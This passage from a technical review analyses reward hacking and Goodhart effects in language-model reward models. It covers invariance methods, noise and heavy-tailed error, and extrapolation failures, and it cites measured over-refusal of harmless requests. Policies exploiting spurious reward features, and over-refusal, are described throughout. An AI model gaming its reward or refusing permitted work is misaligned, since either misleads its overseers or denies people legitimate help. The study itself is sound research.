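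Their theoretical guarantee, however, assumes that no spurious feature is an effect of a causal one. It also assumes perfect rewrites, features that are either present or absent, and a true reward that depends on only a few causal features and products of pairs of them. Under these conditions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal features and the number of rewritten examples. It grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so the designer does not have to name them.

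Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, which contains answer pairs in which the better answer is known. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a design that compares two answers directly, accuracy rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8% with Crome. With the usual Bradley-Terry design, it rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. Most of the gain over RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, came from questions about safety and reasoning.

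Crome beat ordinary training on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench in all six combinations of base model and design, but it lost to RRM in three of them, by 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points. Chat-Hard includes answers that look polished but are wrong or off topic, so it is the part of the benchmark closest to the problem Crome is meant to solve.

They also rebuilt reWordBench, a test that paraphrases inputs or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower there than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. These drops are similar, so Crome's lead on reWordBench comes mostly from its higher accuracy on RewardBench.

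Finally, they used the reward models for best-of-n sampling on 2,985 prompts and asked GPT-4 which of the selected answers was better. The last column below leaves out ties, and the KL column uses the standard formula.

| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Crome wins | Ordinary reward model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
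| 8 | 1.2 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's win rate rises with n, but the ordinary reward model's win rate rises in the same proportion. Crome wins about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every n, and the comparison with RRM gives the same result. Crome's advantage therefore does not grow as optimisation gets stronger, although Srivastava and colleagues take its rising win rate as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features, which appear more often when n is large.

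### Splitting or editing the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, does not require the designer to list spurious features or good qualities. A language model computes a representation of the prompt and answer, in the form of a vector of numbers, and CausalRM splits it into a causal and a non-causal part. A second predictor estimates the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. Another term in the loss requires the two parts together to reproduce the original vector, which preserves its information.

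CausalRM's gains in ranking accuracy over a standard reward model are modest. On mathematics problems like those in training, it picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the standard model. On other collections of mathematics problems, it did so 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0%.

Yang and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by length and compared the average reward in each group. CausalRM's average reward barely changed with length. The other reward models gave clearly lower rewards to longer solutions, the reverse of the bias that researchers usually report. A standard length penalty would have made the bias in these models worse.

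Their other test added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If it was added to each answer independently, a reward model could predict 80% of the training preferences from the phrase alone, which is more than any tested model predicted from the content of unaltered dialogue. The researchers then added the phrase to 30% of all test answers, regardless of quality. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a standard model trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

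This result is better than the training objective would suggest, since the phrase did predict preferences and nothing marked it as spurious. A likely reason is the limit on how much information the causal part can hold. InfoRM, an earlier method that has such a limit but does not split the representation, lost 4.0 points, so most of the improvement may not depend on the split. Since such a limit cannot distinguish spurious features from causal ones, the result may not carry over to other spurious features.

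If the designer has examples of the failure, it is possible to repair a finished reward model without retraining it. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start from pairs that contain a good answer and a flawed version of similar length and structure. They select the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed version, and average the difference between the two internal vectors. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. A typical reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is the internal vector and w is a fixed list of weights. HARVE replaces w with

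w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along the flaw directions. It needs only a few dozen examples of each flaw.

The edit multiplies the reward's sensitivity to movement along those directions by 1 − α, so the edited reward is invariant to such movement only if α = 1. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. The edited models therefore penalise whatever lies along the flaw directions. At 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original preference. This may help in a ranking test, but a policy optimised against such a reward would be rewarded for moving in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues did not optimise a policy against their edited models.

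Liu and colleagues tested HARVE on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers they built to cover 13 kinds of flaw, many of them in legal and compliance work. In some pairs, the flawed answer differs only in lacking necessary caveats. One reward model preferred the version with the caveats only 21% of the time. HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw in all eight models. In the text, they report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points and say that accuracy on the other flaws also rose in every model. However, the gains in the rows of their results table average 24.0 points, and the table shows small falls on the other flaws in three models.

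Performance also rose by about 5 points on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, but nearly half of the total gain came from one model. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose α, so this was not a fully independent test.

Their analysis does show that removing a named feature may not correct the flaws a designer associates with it. When they estimated a direction for general style, such as elaborate and confident writing, and removed only that, average accuracy on the targeted flaws fell by 0.8 points. Removing the complete flaw directions in the same experiment raised it by 16.7 points.

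### Learning from several environments

With data from several environments, the designer does not have to decide which features are spurious and only has to record where each piece of data came from. This method can fail when there are only a few environments, because a combination of spurious features can have the same relation to the target in all of them.

Suppose that good answers exceed bad ones by 3 units of length and 1 unit of citations in data from one group of raters, and by 1 unit of length and 3 units of citations in data from a second group. The random variation is the same in both groups. Neither length nor citations alone passes the test for invariance, but their sum does, because it separates good answers from bad ones by 4 units in both groups. If good answers in a third group were 1 unit shorter and had 1 unit fewer citations than bad ones, the sum would favour the bad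 answers.

Data from the third group would have exposed the problem, but data from a group in which both differences were 2 would not have, because the sum would again be 4. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy. Ten spurious features have ten weights, so a false solution usually exists until there are more than ten environments that differ in suitable ways.

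Training tends to produce the false solution because it predicts better. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a linear model of the data, that a predictor can use features specific to the environments, still satisfy the invariance condition, and have strictly lower error than the best truly invariant predictor. More data from the same environments would not help, since the false solution is already the best one that meets the condition.

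Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariant training gets close to the right predictor in the cases where ordinary training stays biased, but their theorem assumes that the number of environments grows with the number of input dimensions, and faster than that if the relations are not linear. The internal vectors of language models have thousands of dimensions, whereas a preference dataset may come from a handful of rater groups. Halving the permitted distance from the right predictor also multiplies the number of examples in their guarantee by sixteen.

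They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours. Invariant training did much better than ordinary training in the three versions that matched those cases, and neither method was clearly better in the fourth, which involved only covariate shift. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), whose findings suggest that ordinary training still gives the best results on many problems where the data change. Crome, CausalRM and HARVE don't use labelled environments, so their results provide little evidence about whether this approach would work for language-model rewards.

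### What a ranking score predicts

A reward model's ranking accuracy is cheap to measure, and most of the results for Crome and all of those for HARVE are of this kind. What a designer wants to know is how good a policy will be after it has been optimised against the reward. Yang and colleagues measured both. They trained policies with PPO against four reward models and counted how often each policy's final answer was correct. These are the figures for mathematics collections that were not used in training:

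| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The starting policy scored 80.0%. GoalRM (another earlier method for learning better representations) and InfoRM had almost the same ranking accuracy, but their policies ended up nearly 39 points apart. Two reward models can agree on the existing answers in a ranking test but disagree about the new, high-scoring answers that training produces. Comparing ranking scores therefore gives weak evidence about which reward is safer to optimise.

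The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for invariant rewards. The researchers tracked the correctness of final answers, which does not depend on a judge's taste, throughout training on problems like those in the training set. Under the three other rewards, correctness declined to varying degrees, but the predicted rewards did not reflect the decline. Under CausalRM, reward and correctness kept moving together. However, CausalRM's margin over GoalRM, which is not presented as invariant, was only about one point. The experiment therefore shows that CausalRM held up under this amount of training, but it does not establish that invariance was the reason.

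A baseline's performance also depends on the experiment. In *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), InfoRM was the best of the existing methods at limiting over-optimisation, but it collapsed in Yang and colleagues' mathematics test. A new method's large lead over one baseline in one paper may be due as much to the choice of task or settings as to the method.

Beigi and colleagues tried to repair a policy that had already learned to exploit its reward. They inferred a reward from the differences between the policy's answers and those of the model it started from. They then broke this reward into separate features and flagged those that were unusually active in a set of known bad answers. Finally, they trained the policy again with a corrected reward.

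In a synthetic test with a known target, ordinary PPO reached a target score of 3.52, with a gap of 1.86 between the proxy score and the lower target score. Retraining with the flagged features removed raised the target score to 4.21 and cut the gap to 0.62. Penalising those features worked slightly better, with a target score of 4.38 and a gap of 0.41. A stronger KL penalty cut the gap only to 1.42. As with HARVE, the best version went beyond invariance and rewarded the absence of the flagged features. The procedure needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the failure, so it cannot prevent an exploit that nobody has noticed.

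Best-of-n tests fall between ranking tests and reinforcement learning, and they optimise only mildly, by at most 2.5 nats for n = 32. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that the reward wrongly scores very highly. A sample of 32 answers would include such an answer only about 3% of the time, so the flaw would barely affect the results of a test on a few thousand prompts. Reinforcement learning could make the same flaw common, because each time the policy produces such an answer, training makes similar answers more likely.

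Many of the reported win rates also depend on a language model as judge. GPT-4 judged the answers selected by Crome. For open-ended dialogue, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max to compare policies they had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model in the same family. Qwen3-Max chose the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard policy in 12.1%. If a judge favors the same superficial features as a reward model, it will miss the damage those features cause, and it may even penalize a reward that no longer relies on them. The mathematics results avoid this problem because answers can be checked against a key, but most uses of reward models have no answer key.

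### Deciding what counts as spurious

All these methods depend on someone's view of which features ought to matter. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true. Their sycophancy test uses the phrase "Yes, you are right", which a user who is unsure of a correct guess may well want to hear. A reward that is invariant to the phrase gives no credit for that reassurance. Some readers also want long answers for the detail, so raters who choose them are not necessarily making a mistake, and invariance to length would override a real preference.

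The choice can also differ between settings. Liu and colleagues worked with lawyers and treated the removal of caveats as a flaw, because legal advice without its caveats can mislead. Beigi and colleagues flagged needless caveats and hedging phrases as features that a policy had learned to exploit. When they penalised the features flagged for excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. A reward invariant to caveats would be wrong in both settings, because it would neither credit a legal memo for including them nor penalise a simple answer for including too many.

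## Checking for selection on noise (regressional Goodhart)

Even when a designer has correctly identified the spurious features, the reward still contains error that no feature explains. Raters are inconsistent, and a reward model fitted to limited data misjudges some answers in no general pattern. As a result, the highest score overstates the value of the answer that received it, and that answer is usually worse than the best one available.

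*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes between these harms. The loss from choosing the wrong treatment depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, not on its estimate, so correcting the estimate can reduce the loss only if it changes the choice.

### Overstatement and loss

Let V and X be independent and normal with mean zero, let U = V + X, and define

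b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The covariance of U with V − bU is Var(V) − b(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − bU averages zero at every score, and

E[V | U] = bU.

If both variances are 1, then b is 1/2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores 3.55 on average but is worth 1.77. Halving every score removes this overstatement of 1.77 and makes the forecast correct on average. But the ranking stays the same, so the designer still picks the same answer, which is worth on average 0.73 less than the 2.51 they would get if they could see V directly.

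The loss depends on the correlation between U and V, which equals the square root of b. Choosing by score achieves that fraction of what perfect selection would, here 71%. With a correlation of 0.9, it would achieve 90%.

Gao and colleagues derive the same slope and show that it holds approximately for a normal target when the noise is small and bounded instead of normal. Because the slope is always positive, noise of this kind can explain disappointing gains but not the falling target scores in their experiments.

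*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the formula to AI systems that repeatedly test several proposed changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. The overstatement can get worse if the system accepts only changes that seem to help. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The measurement is right on average, but 16% of the time it shows a gain and the system accepts the change. In those cases, the average measured gain is about 0.53 points, while the true effect is a loss of one point.

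### What a Bayesian correction can do

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided". Garrabrant co-wrote both papers, and the two claims are about different things. The first is about the forecast. A Bayes estimate, here U/2, accounts for the noise and so removes the predictable disappointment. The second is true of the error that remains. Individual winners still scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.71, and on average they are still worth 0.73 less than the best available answer. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls this kind of shortfall irreducible error, though a designer with information beyond U could reduce it.

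Demski and Garrabrant concede that using a Bayes estimate may not lead to a better choice, but they give an example in which it does. V is normal with variance 1, and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. V is almost certainly 1.5 if the score is 11.5, and 2 if the score is −8. Choosing the highest raw score from 100 candidates selects the best of the 50 or so that received +10, which gives an average V of about 2.25. Choosing by the Bayes estimate gives nearly 2.51, the average for the best of all 100.

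A milder version of this happens when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose V has variance 1, answer A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and answer B scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The slopes are 1/4 and 1/2, so A has an expected value of 1 and B has an expected value of 1.5. The correction changes the choice from A to B because it uses the designer's knowledge of the error variances, which the raw scores don't include.

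Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayes estimate is often intractable to calculate, and that it deserves trust only if one of the designer's hypotheses describes the world well enough. In the earlier example, a designer who believed the error variance was 0.25 when it was really 1 would forecast 2.84 for an answer worth 1.77. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, which covers online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) also note that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably most of all when the same data are used to select and evaluate a treatment. They propose a separate degree of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

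Another response is to optimise less. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim accepts that the effect is unavoidable under unconstrained optimisation of a fixed, imperfect metric, and he recommends limiting the optimisation or letting people adjust the metric as it proceeds. In the normal model, choosing the best of 10 candidates instead of 100 reduces the overstatement but gives a worse answer, which scores 2.18 and is worth 1.09. Stopping early improves the target only if the expected target eventually falls as the score rises.

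### Why invariance does not remove noise

Pure noise can pass the test for an invariant relation. If V and X have the same distributions in two groups of raters, the average of V at a given score U is U/2 in both groups. The relation is stable, so testing for unstable relations gives no grounds to reject it.

A noisy score can also fail the test even when it contains nothing spurious. Suppose answers to one set of prompts vary more in quality, so that V has a variance of 4 there and 1 elsewhere, while the noise has a variance of 1 everywhere. The slope is then 0.8 for those prompts and 0.5 for the others. Training that enforced the same relation everywhere would penalise this score only because answer quality varies more on some prompts than on others.

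Counterfactual invariance is no more help, because a rater's bad day isn't a feature of the answer that the designer could name.

Invariance does help when some of the apparent noise comes from a feature unrelated to V. Suppose that 0.4 of the error variance of 1 comes from a bias toward length, and that length is unrelated to V and to the rest of the error. Ignoring length reduces the error variance to 0.6, which raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.625 and the value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 1.98. This improvement requires that length carry no information about V, because excluding an informative feature makes selection worse, as in the two-feature example.

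### Getting more information about the target

The direct remedy for noise is a more accurate proxy. If several raters score each answer with independent errors, averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. These are the results for the best of 100 candidates when V and a single rating's error both have variance 1:

| Ratings per answer | Winner's average score | Winner's average V | Overstatement before rescaling | Loss |
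|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

More accurate ratings can help more than additional answers. With a budget of 400 ratings, scoring 100 answers four times each yields a winner worth 2.24, while scoring 400 answers once each yields one worth about 2.10. Reaching 2.24 with single ratings would take about 800 answers.

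For a learned reward model, more labels serve a similar purpose. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and that beyond this point more data led to better target scores after optimisation. Training on the same data four times did not change the target score, but four times as much data improved it substantially. Their labels contained no random mistakes, since the answer that the large reward model scored higher was always labelled as the preferred one, so the proxies' errors came from limited data and limited models.

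Gao and colleagues also consider periodically collecting new labels during training and refitting the reward model. They calculate that this raises the final target score but leaves the regressional part of the shortfall unchanged. They assume that the coefficient they associate with regressional Goodhart is the same in every round, so the calculation can't show whether new labels would reduce it.

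An independent second measure can address either harm, depending on when the designer uses it. In the example, a new rating of the winner alone averages 1.77. This removes the overstatement without any assumption about variances, but too late to affect the choice. Using new ratings to choose among the leading candidates also reduces the loss.

The errors in the two measures must be independent. If half of the error variance is common to all raters, adding raters can't reduce the error variance of their average below 0.5, and the best of 100 is worth at most 2.05, the same as with two fully independent ratings. Invariance complements extra ratings here, because a length penalty may remove a shared preference for length, which averaging can't.

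Splitting the data doesn't guarantee independence either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to outcomes across a range of treatments. According to the line, the largest treatment is best and has a good outcome, but its actual outcome is zero. A second line fitted to separate data has the same error, because a straight line is the wrong model for these outcomes.

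### When large errors are not rare enough

So far the error has been normal, so very large errors have been extremely rare. The results change if the error is heavy-tailed, which has an exact definition: for every t > 0, however small,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows.

In other words, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and the designer accepts only answers that score at least 10. If the error is also normal with variance 1, the accepted answers have an average V of about 5. If the error X instead satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, the average is about 0.2, because a high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptional answer. With this second kind of error, raising the threshold to 100 lowers the average to about 0.02, so making selection stricter eventually loses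 nearly all the improvement in V that milder selection produced.

In this example, even the Bayes estimate changes which answer is chosen. The expected V is about 1 for an answer that scores exactly 4 and about 0.3 for one that scores exactly 10, so a designer who knew the error distribution would prefer the lower-scoring answer. But that error distribution is hard to learn, because learning it requires target values for answers with very rare scores.

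Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. For selection above a threshold, they assume V and X are independent. If X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the selected answers falls back toward the average without selection as the threshold rises. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

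Their first theorem on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not assume independence. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by making a few extreme outputs less rare. With the 1/x² error, one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A policy that raises the frequency of such outputs to one in 1,000 increases the average error by about 20, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.01 nats. The other 999 outputs in every 1,000 are unchanged, so the average V hardly moves if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

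The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. Best-of-n sampling cannot produce the jump in the example, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, while the example's policy multiplies some probabilities by 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a class of rewards that includes some with heavy tails, but not those with power-law tails such as 1/x².

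For light tails, Kwa and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, which does require V and X to be independent. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because of independence, this policy shifts V just as it would if there were no error, and the average V grows without limit as β approaches zero.

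As stated, this theorem is slightly too broad because it covers every light-tailed error, including exponential error. If V and X are exponential with means of 0.5 and 1, the achievable reward becomes infinite once β falls to 1, when the average V has only risen to 1. The argument is sound when the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does.

### What the tests on reward models show

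Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which should settle at a stable value if the tail follows a power law. Rewards for the Llama passages looked roughly normal, while Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous.

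They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards, because random sampling rarely finds extremes. The best string was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Catastrophic Goodhart instead requires enormous gains in reward for little KL divergence.

The tests measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if another heavy tail cancelled it. That is reasonable, but 16,000 passages provide little evidence about events that occur once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Results from two fairly small models are also weak evidence about other rewards, some of which,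 such as financial returns, are known to be heavy-tailed.

The tests also did not check whether error and target are independent, and Kwa and colleagues expect them to be dependent. They suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw target scores fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### Weak and strong Goodhart laws

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same question through the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. This correlation approaches zero under their weak law and becomes negative under their strong law. They assume that V and X are independent, except in one worst case.

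When V lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V of the answers that pass the threshold rises with the threshold and then stays level. It levels off because, once an answer needs a positive error to pass, the amount by which it passes has the same distribution whatever its V, so among these answers the score contains no information about quality.

When the error follows a power law, answers with a lower V tend to pass the threshold by more. They need a larger error to reach it, and under a power law the expected excess grows in proportion to the error needed. The correlation between score and V among top scorers becomes negative, and the average V falls back to its starting level. If the target also follows a power law, the proxy becomes an excellent guide when the target has the heavier tail, and a harmful one when the error's tail is much heavier.

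When V and X are both normal, the correlation among top scorers also falls to zero, but very slowly, and the average V keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from these results. If the overall correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, they suggest selecting no more strictly than the top 49%. By the same rule, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for normal error, where selection with a correlation of 0.9 loses only a tenth of the possible gain. It doesn't fit all power laws either. In their own example with a power-law target, selection becomes harmful only at about one candidate in four million.

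Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define the outcomes mainly by what happens to the average V as the score threshold rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of U and V among top scorers | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
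| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The 2025 paper's labels do not match those of the 2024 paper. Independent power-law error with a bounded target is strong Goodhart in the 2024 sense, because the correlation turns negative. It is only weak Goodhart in the 2025 sense, because the average V returns to its starting level rather than falling to its minimum.

### Error that depends on the target

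For jointly normal V and X, Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the regression formula to

slope = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)).

They conclude that dependence between target and error does not change the nature of Goodhart's law when both are light-tailed. But their proof covers only the jointly normal case, where the relation between score and target is linear. Any proxy positively correlated with the target then remains useful at every score, but this is not guaranteed for other light-tailed distributions.

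Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. V is normal with variance 1. Mediocre answers, with V between −1 and 1, have normal error with variance 4, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every value of V, yet almost all very high scores come from mediocre answers, because only their scores can exceed V. The average V among top scorers approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because a mediocre answer with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error than the others to reach the same score. Their conclusion still holds, because the average V stops improving however high the score gets.

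*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds an outright decline in a setting closer to practice. Each answer is right or wrong, and the scores are normal within each group. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-n first becomes more accurate and then less. The turning point is roughly

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

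If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. A test with 32 samples would reveal the problem in the first case but show only improvement in the second.

The worst cases occur when the error depends on V and has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of V, but a heavier tail where V is lower. The average V of the selected answers then falls without limit.

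### Whether removing a feature thins the tail

Making a reward invariant to a feature could do more than reduce the variance of the error if that feature produces the extreme errors. Suppose the error is the sum of a normal part and an independent part with the 1/x² tail. If the heavy-tailed part comes from something the designer can identify, such as a citation count that occasionally runs into the thousands, removing it raises the average V of answers scoring at least 10 from about 0.2 to about 5. If length accounts for the normal part instead, removing length lowers the variance but leaves the average near 0.2, because the heavy-tailed part still produces most of the extreme errors.

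A designer who only wants a thinner tail can cap the reward. But if the target is heavy-tailed, a cap removes real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were capped. A cap also doesn't make a bad proxy good. In the legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk had capped every component of their reward, and it was still a bad proxy.

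Giving the error a lighter tail can make selection worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the target V is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mostly where V is small. Selection then drives the average V towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer therefore has to look at the error and the target together to know whether removing a feature has helped.

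Score distributions alone are not enough to tell whether selection favors noise. Taking the logarithm of a positive reward makes its tail much thinner, but best-of-n still picks the same answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the proxy reward separately for each prompt to decide how cautiously to select. That may be useful for adjusting selection, but it doesn't distinguish high scores that come from V from those that come from X.

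*Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a more informative approach by comparing the proxy-score ranks of answers in a fixed pool with their true value V. The comparison requires labelled outcomes, but rescaling the scores does not affect it. To test an invariant reward, a designer could generate 100,000 answers from the starting policy and rank them with the original reward and again with the invariant one. Scoring takes little compute, and people would need to judge only a sample from the top 10%, the top 1% and the top 0.1% of each ranking. If the average V falls between the top 1% and the top 0.1% under the original reward but keeps rising under the invariant one, removing the feature has corrected errors at the extreme. If V falls under both, the damaging errors come from something else.

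## Checking for optimisation beyond the data (extremal Goodhart)

A designer can collect labels for the best of 100,000 existing answers, because the starting policy already produces them. But reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any in the training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the extrapolation is wrong.

### Three reasons an extrapolation fails

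The reward may rely on a spurious feature, it may oversimplify the effect of a causal feature, or that effect may change at extreme values. Invariance addresses only the first problem.

Suppose the answers in the training data run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more correct steps. A reward model that rewards length will give a 2,000-word answer a very high score regardless of its content. If the link between length and quality is stronger for some groups of prompts than for others, invariant training can use this difference to remove length from the reward. The designer doesn't need labels for 2,000-word answers, because the reward no longer depends on length.

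This only works if the reward also ignores length in the new answers. The penalty that Wang and colleagues used compares scores across training answers, so a neural network can satisfy it and still respond to length above 300 words. A reward that ignores length also does not show when length does harm. In the legal experiment, for example, it would not have penalised answers so long that the token limit cut off their verdicts.

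Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases, neither of which requires a spurious feature. In model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the designer has fitted too simple a version of it. For example, a low-degree polynomial may fit well where the higher-order terms are small, but selection then moves towards the region where they matter.

Let the target be V = C − 0.1C², where C is a causal feature such as the amount of detail, and suppose the training data contain only values of C between 0 and 2. The straight line R = 0.1 + 0.8C overestimates V by 0.1(C − 1)², which is never more than 0.1 in that range. Outside it, the error grows quickly:

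| C | Target V | Reward R | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The target peaks at C = 5, so optimising R first raises V and then lowers it, even though C really does determine V.

In principle, data from the same range can reveal the curve, but it takes a lot of data. If C is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the designer needs about 4,500 ratings before the estimated curvature is likely to be two standard errors from zero. Even then, and even if the designer knows the relation is quadratic, the forecast of V at C = 10 would have a standard error of about 4.

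In a change in regime, the relation is different at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples: instruments read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Suppose V = C − 0.1C² holds only up to C = 3, and V is −5 beyond that. A designer who has worked out the exact formula from data below C = 2 will still forecast V = 2.5 at C = 5, and no amount of further data from below C = 2 would correct the forecast.

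### Why invariance leaves the extrapolation open

The environment definition of invariance applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. If C lies between 0 and 2 in every environment, the definition does not constrain the reward at C = 10. So two rewards that agree up to C = 2 are equally invariant, however much they differ beyond it.

Adding an environment in which C reaches 6 would help by supplying new labels, which ordinary training could use just as well. Invariance would not contribute, because between 2 and 6 the designer would have data from only that environment and nothing to compare them with. Counterfactual invariance doesn't help either, since it concerns the named spurious feature, and the error here is in how the reward uses C.

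Invariant training can even wrongly penalise a feature because its relationship with V is curved. Suppose C is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in another, and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second. A method that fits linear predictors and penalises features whose slopes differ would penalise C, although C determines V in the same way in both environments. A designer who sees slopes differ should try a more flexible model before dropping the feature.

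### The measured rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before the target score falls. A 6-billion-parameter model defined the target and labelled the data for proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They kept 10% of the 100,000 labelled pairs for testing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the target scores to have a variance of 1.

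Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. After trying various formulas, they settled on these for the average target score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

They fitted α and β separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β sets how quickly that gain is lost. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

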